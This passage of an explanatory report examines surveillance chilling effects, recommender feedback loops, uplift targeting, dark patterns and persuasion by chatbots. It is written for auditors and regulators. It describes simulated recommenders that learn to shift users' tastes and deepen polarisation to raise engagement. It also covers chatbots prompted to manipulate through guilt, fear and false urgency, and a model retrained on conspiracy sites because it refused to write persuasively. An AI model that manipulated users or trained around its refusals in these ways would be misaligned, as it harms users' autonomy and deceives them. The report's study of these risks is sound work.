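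The main difficulty is working out what would have happened to the traffic without Snowden's disclosures. Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% in the same month, and subtracting that general decline leaves roughly 10 points of the 25% drop. Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with groups of less sensitive articles. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, compared with 2% for articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", and 19% for articles on domestic security agencies, though the 19% drop was not statistically significant. When he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the drop became 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security articles. The extra fall in views of sensitive articles is between 7 and 24 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

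*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. This could explain much of the long decline, but it is less likely to explain a sudden drop, and it should have affected the comparison articles too. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, so some of the fall may be that interest fading.

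Penney also acknowledges that he had no true control group, couldn't tell which countries the readers were in, and couldn't know whether they had found the same information elsewhere. Some may well have done so, since other researchers found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, rose sharply after June 2013. An earlier study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell 5%, but the drop lasted only a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

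Penney also asked 415 people how likely they were to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Most people would probably have kept reading, but only a minority would have to stop to produce an effect of the size he found.

### Fear or conformity

Penney found no evidence that anybody had been punished for reading Wikipedia, so he doubted that fear of prosecution could explain the whole effect. His later book, also called *Chilling Effects* (2025), criticises the conventional theories. *Book review* (Chen, 2026) describes the traditional theory as expecting Orwellian repression of speech across society. Penney puts more weight on conformity, arguing that people who feel watched move towards what they think others expect of them. On this view, surveillance can change behaviour even when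 people have no particular penalty in mind, and it can influence what they say as well as silence them.

Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan partly tests the two explanations. In November 2023, he randomly assigned 5,025 online survey respondents to three groups. One read a reminder that the government might be able to see their online activity, another read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and the third read ordinary instructions. All then answered sensitive questions about protests, sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine, plus a harmless one about working hours.

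The reminder raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on the harmless question, and the privacy assurance changed nothing. On the protest question, fewer people gave an answer on either side, and refusals rose by about 4 points. This looks more like people falling silent than adopting the approved opinion. The result is only suggestive, since a survey that lets people refuse makes silence easy.

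The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't. Karpa thinks this is because better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous, but he allows that the others may already have been refusing as often as they ever would. For each sensitive question, about 30% of the group given ordinary instructions refused to answer, and the experiment can't show how many of them did so out of fear. It measures the effect of one more reminder in a country where people already expect surveillance, so it may understate the total effect. It also measures survey answers, which differ from what people say to friends or do on the street.

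In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues studied everyday internet use in a democracy. Over six weeks in 2023, 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a short notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. For each prompt, the researchers randomised whether the material mentioned data collection. For example, one version of an article covered new abortion bans in US states, and the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. The researchers then asked participants to share an opinion, search for information or disclose something about themselves, or to say how comfortable they would feel doing so.

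After people read about data collection, their own comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale, and their odds of being comfortable with a search fell by 13%. When the researchers compared different people, however, those who had seen more of these articles were less comfortable with searching but not with sharing an opinion.

The articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. The drop in comfort may therefore come partly from the articles' other content, since a story about women deleting an app is alarming for more than one reason. The researchers also excluded two of the 19 topics because the articles on them had not increased the sense of being watched, an understandable choice that may make the effect look a little more consistent than it was.

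Results from other studies are mixed. In a Swiss survey, between 20% and 45% of internet users said they held back from various online activities because of data collection, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A study of Hong Kong after its national security law found no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and were more politically engaged. Overall, a small chilling effect is likely in many settings, but nobody has a reliable figure for its size across a whole society.

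### Protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examined whether facial recognition reduces political unrest in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government purchasing contracts. A simple comparison would mislead because police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, so the places with the most technology would also be those with the most unrest.

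The researchers got round this problem by using the weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest, for example by making it easier or harder to gather, but can't be changed by police purchases. They estimated how strongly certain weather conditions raised unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, and found that the effect was weaker where police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of the technology, roughly the difference between an average prefecture and a well-equipped one, cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The same increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras combined cut it by half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

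Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or more modern local governments. Police forces also hired fewer people after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, so software appears to have replaced some patrols.

The weather is random, but police forces choose whether to buy facial recognition, and those that do may also have better informers or harsher commanders. The researchers could check only some of these differences, such as police hiring and the career incentives of local politicians. Their basic estimate meets only a loose threshold for statistical significance, though it becomes stronger with a full set of controls. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests.

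Censorship is another concern, because unrest would appear to fall if the same police forces also kept it out of the news. Beraja and his co-authors reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that their results are similar for more and less sensitive events.

Their data can't show why unrest fell. People may have stayed at home because they feared being identified, or police may have found the organisers first. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, argues that research on surveillance and protest has inconsistent findings partly because it treats these two mechanisms as one. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move a short distance away, whereas facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and act before a protest grows. That would fit the finding that cameras alone did little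 in China.

Surveys can show whether people hold back out of fear, whereas early action against organisers is more likely to appear in detention records. Protesters may also adapt instead of giving up, so a decline in street protests doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped protesting. oiip's *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* describes "self-shielded" protest, in which people limit their exposure to surveillance, and leaves open whether it can become an effective alternative to mass demonstrations.

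## Tracing how feeds, offers and interfaces steer choices

An operator who wants to steer people without penalties has to find out what influences them, usually by repeating five steps. The system observes what people do, infers what they will respond to, chooses an intervention, measures the response and updates its estimates. An auditor should look for all five. A shop that greets returning customers by name observes and intervenes, but it can't get better at steering them unless it also measures whether the greeting increases sales.

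Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours in the app. From this record the platform builds an "embedding", a long list of numbers that represents the user's tastes. When the user opens the app, a program narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and gives each a score, roughly as follows:

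score = *w*₁ × predicted viewing time + *w*₂ × predicted chance of a like + *w*₃ × predicted chance of a share

The 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores go to the phone, and the user's reactions feed into the next round of scores.

The company builds its goals into the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₃. Suppose the program predicts that a user will watch clip A for two minutes with a 10% chance of liking it, and clip B for one minute with a 60% chance. If a minute and a like each count for 1, A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.6, so A ranks higher. If a like counts for 3, B ranks higher, with 2.8 to A's 2.3. The predictions are the same in both cases, so an auditor who examines only the data and the predictions will miss the choice of weights that determined the ranking.

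### What a profile needs to contain

*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* distinguishes explicit profiles, which use what people have volunteered, from predictive profiles, which use what companies have seen them do. The American retailer Target used explicit profiles to build predictive ones. Its analysts looked for patterns in the purchases of customers who had told the company they were pregnant, and used them to create a "pregnancy prediction" score. When other customers began to shop in the same way, Target sent them booklets about nappies and similar products, although they had not told the company they were pregnant.

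According to Bruegel's *The dark side of artificial intelligence* (2022), Facebook likes, a very ordinary signal, are enough to predict sexual orientation, political views and the use of addictive substances with high accuracy.

Some steering, such as contextual advertising, needs no personal profile. Advertisers target these ads by the page's subject, language, time of day, rough location or even the weather. A lender that advertises quick loans at two in the morning on a forum about debt may reach desperate people without holding any records about them. The amount of personal data a system holds is therefore a poor measure of how much it steers people.

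### Predicting who will act and finding who can be moved

An advertiser with a limited budget can send its message to the people most likely to buy or to the people whose chance of buying the message would raise most. The second quantity is the conditional uplift:

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

*X* is what the company knows about a person. *Y*(1) is 1 if the person buys after getting the message and 0 if not, and *Y*(0) is defined the same way for that person without the message. E is the average over everyone whose known characteristics are *x*.

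| | Buys without the message | Buys with the message | Uplift | Extra sales per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 21% | 1 point | 10 |
| Group B | 4% | 9% | 5 points | 50 |

A program that predicts purchases targets group A, while an uplift model, which predicts how much a message changes the chance of a purchase, targets group B. Of every 1,000 people who get the message, 210 buy in group A and 90 in group B. But 200 of the 210 would have bought anyway, so the message adds only 10 sales in group A, compared with 50 in group B. A sales report that counts all purchases can therefore make group A look like the better choice.

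Nobody can observe uplift in one person because, as *Robust Uplift Modeling with Large-Scale Contexts for Real-time Marketing* (2025) explains, each person either gets the message or does not, so one of the two outcomes stays hidden. Companies instead estimate uplift for a group by withholding the message from a random part of it and comparing the share of people who buy with and without the message. An auditor who finds such a holdout group knows that the company can measure its influence, and can ask for the figures.

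*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) tested uplift models on a dataset from the advertising company Criteo. In a simulated campaign, contacting the 20% of people with the highest predicted uplift was 3.9 times as efficient as contacting people at random. 98% of the estimates for individuals were uncertain, but errors about individuals tend to cancel out across a large group. A company can therefore steer a crowd profitably without knowing much about how its advert affects any one person.

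*Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) warns that biases are common in online marketing data and that researchers have paid little attention to how they affect uplift models. For example, if a company has mostly sent messages to people it already thought were keen, the people who got none are a poor comparison group.

Doctors can use uplift to decide whom to help. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) examined which patients gain most from a nationwide programme of home blood pressure monitoring. After six months, 74.2% of participants had their blood pressure under control, compared with 69.0% of matched patients outside the programme. Among those who started with uncontrolled blood pressure, the figures were 62.6% and 50.4%, a gap of about 12 points instead of 5. A clinic with too few places should offer them first to patients with uncontrolled blood pressure.

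The uplift figure doesn't show why a group responds. People in group B may never have heard of the product, or they may find it hard to say no. Either reason would produce the same 5-point uplift, and the model would select the group in both cases. A regulator therefore needs to know who the persuadable people are as well as how many there are.

### Automated trial and error

An uplift model evaluates a message that somebody has already chosen. Software can also choose the message by testing several versions of a headline, button or offer, counting the responses, and showing the most successful version to more users. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

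Suppose 3% of users buy from one version of a page and 2% from another. If 10,000 users are split evenly between them, the company makes 150 + 100 = 250 sales. A program that has found the better version might show it to 9,500 users and the other to 500, for 285 + 10 = 295 sales. Showing everyone the better version would bring 300 sales, but the program could then no longer detect whether people's responses had changed and the other version had begun to sell more.

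By the usual statistical standards, a test comparing two versions needs about 3,800 users for each to tell a 3% response rate from a 2% one. A small shop with 100 visitors a day would need two and a half months, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could finish in minutes and then repeat the test for separate groups.

The program counts sales, not the reasons for them. The winning page might describe the product more clearly, or it might hide the delivery charge until the last step. Even if a designer moved the charge only to make the page tidier, and nobody in the company meant to mislead anyone, the program would keep the change because it sold more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of a recommender that steers users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put so much time into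 it. The paper also stresses that an incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, since the system may have too little data or training to learn how. An auditor therefore has to look at what the system does as well as at its target.

Trial and error can also make a company seem to understand its users better than it does. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) examines how platforms make their predictions look better by changing people's behaviour. If a program predicts that 100 particular users will buy, but only 60 would do so unprompted, a discount that persuades another 20 raises its success rate from 60% to 80%. The program is still no better at predicting what those users would have done without the discount.

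### Ranking for long-run engagement

The programs described so far count immediate responses, but many platforms now try to keep users coming back for months. This goal can reward a program for changing what people like.

Suppose a user clicks on calm clips half the time, and on provocative clips 40% of the time at first but 70% of the time after seeing one. A program that maximises only the chance of the next click always picks the calm clip, because 50% beats 40%, and gets 5.0 clicks on average over ten views. A program that maximises total clicks over the ten views shows provocative clips throughout and gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. It is ahead after two views, by 1.1 to 1.0. The extra clicks come entirely from the change in the user, but in the company's records they look like evidence that the feed suits this person better.

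Engineers can build the second kind of program with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which sequences bring the largest total reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds on simulated users. They scored each program by how well the chosen items matched users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed on a random feed, which was a rough substitute for having no recommender.

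| Program | Match with current tastes (engagement) | Match with initial tastes | Match with tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts long-run engagement, with a penalty for moving tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run program got the most engagement, but it changed users' tastes so much that they ended up choosing things they would have got nothing from at the start. The program that counted only the next click also changed tastes, but less. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced the long-run program's engagement by about 30%, so a company would probably not adopt it voluntarily.

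These results show that the effect is possible but not that it is common. Carroll and colleagues made some tastes easier to serve than others, which gave the program an incentive to move users towards them. They also designed their simulated users to adopt convenient tastes. The researchers point out that nobody had yet measured how much this happens on real platforms.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied the same danger in political news. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender influencing a user's opinions in order to increase later engagement. Their program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Based on research into polarisation,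 they designed the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side.

The program learned to test what a user liked first. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, until they had become more partisan. For the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift centrists, because the rule gave it no way to do so.

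The program could only exploit polarisation because the researchers had built it into the experiment, so the results provide no evidence about how real readers react. A simpler, harmless program that tried sources at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the best got about as many clicks. A company would therefore lose little by using the simpler program, but training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy.

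Large platforms optimise for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this. Return visits come too late and too rarely to train a program on directly, so the engineers looked for early signs of them. Among users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% went on to at least three active days in each of the next two. Saving images and moving from one related image to the next, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", were among the best signs of this increase. Quick browsing through many images was not among the best signs once they had adjusted for how much each user saw.

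Pinterest's ranking program now gives an image credit for what the user does in the rest of the session, with less credit the later the action comes. Randomised tests showed gains in engagement and retention, and the company uses the method for its home feed, search and notifications. The tests did not measure whether users' tastes changed. Parts of the method may well be good for users, since it marks down images that people open and abandon within a second. Still, it scores an image partly by what the user goes on to do, and in the simulations that was the kind of reward that changed tastes. It also works with ordinary prediction models, so an auditor who only asks whether a company uses reinforcement learning could miss it.

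Luo and colleagues provide evidence from real users of a platform that was trying to get people to stop watching. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once they had received one video. About 18% of the chosen users received one, compared with 2% of the others. In the chosen group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

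The researchers think that the ranking program had underestimated how much some users like celebrities, and that it supplied more celebrity videos once the reminders revealed this. On this account, the program discovered a taste rather than creating one. It is hard to tell from viewing records alone, because someone the campaign had turned into a fan would have a similar viewing record. The effect is also surprisingly large for one boosted clip of less than thirty seconds, so it would be good to see the test repeated on another platform. But the test randomly assigned real users, and nobody at the company had set out to keep people awake.

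Users can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own tastes. In the model, recommendations no longer directly affect what these users think in the long run. This too is a mathematical result, and it only helps people who notice their tastes drifting.

### Deceptive design, timing and prices

Feeds steer people by selecting the content they see, but a company can also vary the page where someone makes a decision and the timing and price of an offer. Deceptive design, or dark patterns, means building interfaces to push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* explains how these interfaces exploit cognitive biases, mental shortcuts that lead people into predictable errors. The table lists common types of deceptive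 design.

| Type | What the user meets | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | A box for travel insurance that already has a tick in it | People tend to leave defaults alone |
| Hidden costs | A service fee that appears only on the last page | People who have filled in four pages don't want to start again |
| False urgency or scarcity | A countdown that restarts when the page reloads, or "only 2 left" when the warehouse is full | People decide before they have compared alternatives |
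| Obstruction | One click to subscribe, a phone call in office hours to cancel | People put off tedious tasks |
| Confirmshaming | A refusal button with the words "No thanks, I like paying more" | People avoid an embarrassing answer |
| Disguised advert | An advert that looks like the download button | People click before they look closely |
| Nagging | The same request for access to contacts every time the app opens | People give in to make it stop |

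A pre-ticked box is the same for everyone and needs no personal data. Such designs become part of the loop when a company tests several versions and keeps the one that sells most, or shows a countdown only to people who have hurried before. An auditor can spot a fixed design by opening the page once, but needs several accounts with different histories to detect a data-driven one.

Timing can matter as much as the offer. *Estimating the Effect of Timing on Coupon Effectiveness* (2026) uses an uplift model to estimate how a coupon's effect on later purchases depends on when the user gets it. This is routine marketing, but the same technique could find moments when people are tired or upset. Bruegel describes a theoretical study of "prime vulnerability moments", in which a platform detects when a user is likely to buy on impulse and advertises products at that moment, including poor ones. In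 that model the user ends up worse off, but the study doesn't measure how often platforms do this.

Bruegel also mentions passengers who complained that Uber charged them more when their phone battery was low, although battery level is not officially part of the company's pricing model. Two people can test this by standing in the same place with the same phone model, one battery nearly full and the other nearly empty, and requesting the same ride many times, swapping phones between rounds. A single comparison proves little because fares change from minute to minute.

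Coupons let a shop quietly charge people different prices. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) separates how likely a user is to click without a coupon from the effect of coupons of different sizes. A shop can use such estimates to look for the smallest discount that gets someone to buy. If a jacket costs €50 and one shopper would pay up to €45, a €6 coupon wins a sale at €44. Another shopper who would pay €60 would buy the jacket anyway, so they get no coupon and pay €50.

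### A program that learned to steer people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether software can find weaknesses in how people choose on its own. They first trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of people playing simple games. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this network towards a goal, so that it could practise at length without human players. Finally, the adversary played against new people recruited online.

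In the first game, people chose repeatedly between a left and a right square, and a smiley face meant that they had won a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one side by deciding before each choice which squares held a reward. It had to give each side exactly 25 rewards. The 157 participants picked the target side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest.

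In simulated games, the system put rewards on the favoured side when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other side when the player was unlikely to choose that side. This met the rule on equal rewards, but players rarely saw the evidence that would have changed their minds. Auditors should therefore not accept equal treatment as proof of a company's neutrality. A shop could list two suppliers equally often and still show one of them only at times when nobody buys.

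The second game asked people to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another, rarer one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. Unlike in the first game, the adversary received no information about the person playing. It had learned from 770 earlier players that people make more of these errors late in the task, so it moved more of the rare symbols there.

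In the third, a trust game, each participant received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than versions that repaid at random or aimed for fairness. When the researchers gave the same kind of program the goal of an equal outcome, the gap between the two players shrank, so whether the technique hurts people depends on the goal it is given.

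The games were very stripped-down. Participants got 40 cents plus small winnings, had no other information, and couldn't ask a friend or leave for a competitor, and the adversary controlled all the feedback that mattered. It also needed a good model of the population it was steering. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58% when tested on a model that imitated people. Outside the laboratory, each decision should be harder to steer, but a real platform gets far more attempts.

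### When better data help the buyer

The trust game suggests that the same capability can help or harm. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, models when a profit-maximising platform will do each. In the model, a product is either good, and worth 1 to the buyer, or bad, and worth 0. Only bad products can be "glossy", and the gloss temporarily hides bad news about them from users. Ali Makhdoumi, a co-author of the paper, gives impulse buying as an example of a force that platforms can predict and use, in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*.

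Suppose that a platform sells 100 products and buyers know that 60 are good, 20 are bad and plain, and 20 are bad and glossy, but not which are which. The price of each equals the buyer's estimate that it is good, which is 0.60. If the platform knows no more than the buyer, the buyer pays 0.60 for something worth 0.60 on average. Now let data from similar customers show the platform which products are glossy:

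- If it recommends only the other 80, of which 60 are good, the buyer gets 0.75 on average for 0.60.
- If it recommends the glossy 20, the buyer gets nothing for 0.60.

Which product the platform recommends depends on how long a bad product keeps its gloss. Until the gloss fades, buyers hear no bad news, become more confident and pay more. Suppose bad news then takes a month on average to arrive. A bad product that stays glossy for two weeks sells for about six weeks, so the platform earns more by recommending a good product, which goes on selling. If the gloss lasts ten months, the bad product sells for about eleven and can be the more profitable recommendation. The extra data raise the platform's profit in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from rising profits whether customers are gaining or losing.

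More choice can make the harm worse. When the gloss is long-lived and the platform has many products that look about equally good, adding another lowers the buyer's expected benefit, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one. If each product has a 20% chance of being glossy, a platform with five products has at least one glossy product 67% of the time, and a platform with twenty almost always does.

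The model isn't based on data, so it can't show how often platforms behave this way. Its most important assumption is that buyers don't realise what the platform has learned about the products, which the economists think is realistic. Buyers who understood this could treat any recommendation other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation, and then the platform could not use its extra knowledge. In practice, much depends on how quickly people find out that they have bought something bad. They can tell within half an hour that a film is dull, but may not discover for years that a food supplement is useless or a pension plan is poor.

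## Tracing how conversational AI steers people

Conversational AI, meaning a chatbot built on a large language model, writes each reply for the person using it, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. Suppose someone is wondering whether to buy a sleep supplement. A feed can show them an enthusiastic review, but if they scroll past it, the ranking program can only infer why. A chatbot user types the reason, perhaps a worry about feeling groggy at work, and the next reply can address it. By then the user may also have mentioned their job, budget and the divorce that is keeping them awake.

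The operator can therefore observe, intervene and measure the response within a few minutes. Conversation also seems to persuade people more than a written message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared people who read a 200-word political message written by a model with people who discussed the issue with the same model. The conversation changed opinions 41% more than the message with one model and 52% more with another.

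Large language models are about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible, although results varied widely between studies. But a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time, so an equally persuasive chatbot could still influence far more people.

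In nearly all these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to persuade. The results show what an operator could achieve with such an instruction, but they are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone consults for a recipe or a tax question.

### The supply of facts

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and his co-authors ran the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to move them towards one side, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

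| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
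| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the user | 0.4 |

The instruction to use facts raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two techniques that human campaigners favour did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences.

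The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of opinion change. This evidence is weaker because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.76, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

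A model with web search rated 81% of the AI systems' 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy was lower when the researchers told the systems to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with that instruction and 78% with others. In one experiment with GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56%.

False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts producing false ones.

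The researchers also estimated that an operator who combined the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. Each conversation would contain about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments contained fewer than six claims, about one of them false. In a nine-minute conversation, 22 claims would mean one every 25 seconds, too fast for anybody to check. The transcript would contain evidence and argument and look like honest persuasion, so an audit has to include checking the facts.

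A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. The main doubt is whether people would have these conversations outside a paid study. Participants could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, but Hackenburg and his co-authors doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with a chatbot in their own time.

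### Training a model to persuade

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and the second model chose one, which automated trial and error within the conversation. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computers, where no AI company's rules apply.

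In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues got a different result about which kind of training works. They first trained a version of the same small model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. On ten political issues, 835 Americans read either the resulting texts, texts by GPT-4 or a neutral text.

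Training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage, and training on the pairs added only 0.03. In Hackenburg's experiments, imitating successful conversations had no reliable effect, but choosing between drafts helped. The results may differ because Hackenburg's model could already hold a persuasive conversation, while Dalmiere's had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites and so had more to gain from good examples.

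### Why studies disagree about personal data

Personal data added little to AI models' persuasiveness in tests by Hackenburg and his colleagues, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume it is the main source of its power. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point.

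Other researchers found much larger gains. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles had more influence than untailored ones. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent won 64.4% of the time.

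Some accounts also give the debate result as an 81.2% increase in odds, which is equivalent. An even contest has odds of 1, and raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812, which is a chance of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%.

Dalmiere and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that personalisation is decisive, but the studies made different comparisons. The 64.4% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data against a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with a machine. Hackenburg compared models with and without the data, which isolates the data's effect. Matz and her co-authors relied partly on people's own ratings of a message's persuasiveness, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion.

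Sample size also matters. The meta-analysis lists 300 people for each of its two comparisons from the debate study, too few to detect an effect of half a point on a 100-point scale. Small studies therefore tend to report either no effect or a large one. A profile may also add little to a conversation because people reveal their opinions as they talk, whereas the writer of a single message has only the profile to go on. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

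The meta-analysis can't settle the question, since the debate study was the only one of the seven to use personalisation. Newer experiments mostly suggest small effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six appeals for cancer charities and let them divide ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 and human writers tailored some appeals to one of 24 groups, defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Appeals matched to the reader did better in one experiment with 642 people, and appeals written for the wrong group did worse in another with 658. A company that uses inaccurate profiles can therefore be less persuasive than if it had used none.

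Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared adverts written by models and by human experts. When both tailored their adverts to a personality trait, 51.1% of 400 participants preferred the model's. In a second test, the adverts used general appeals such as authority and popularity, and 59.1% of 800 participants preferred the model's. These tests don't measure what tailoring adds, but they suggest that a company can get persuasive adverts from a model without using personal profiles. In Dalmiere's experiment, GPT-4's texts drew on each reader's profile but did no better than a neutral text.

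Most of these studies used fairly bland personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that many of them only reframe the same message to fit the person's background, for instance by mentioning schools to a teacher. Data about debt, illness or loneliness could have a larger effect, but these studies provide little evidence either way. But if a political chatbot knows only a user's age and opinions, deleting that profile would probably reduce its influence very little.

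### Emotional pressure

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. One of the British policy questions was whether police should be able to use live facial recognition.

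Participants stated a preference, received one-sided information and then stated their preference again. A third of them read the information on cards. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. For the rest, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. The table shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or the chatbot favoured.

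| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (odds ratio 1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Investment | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

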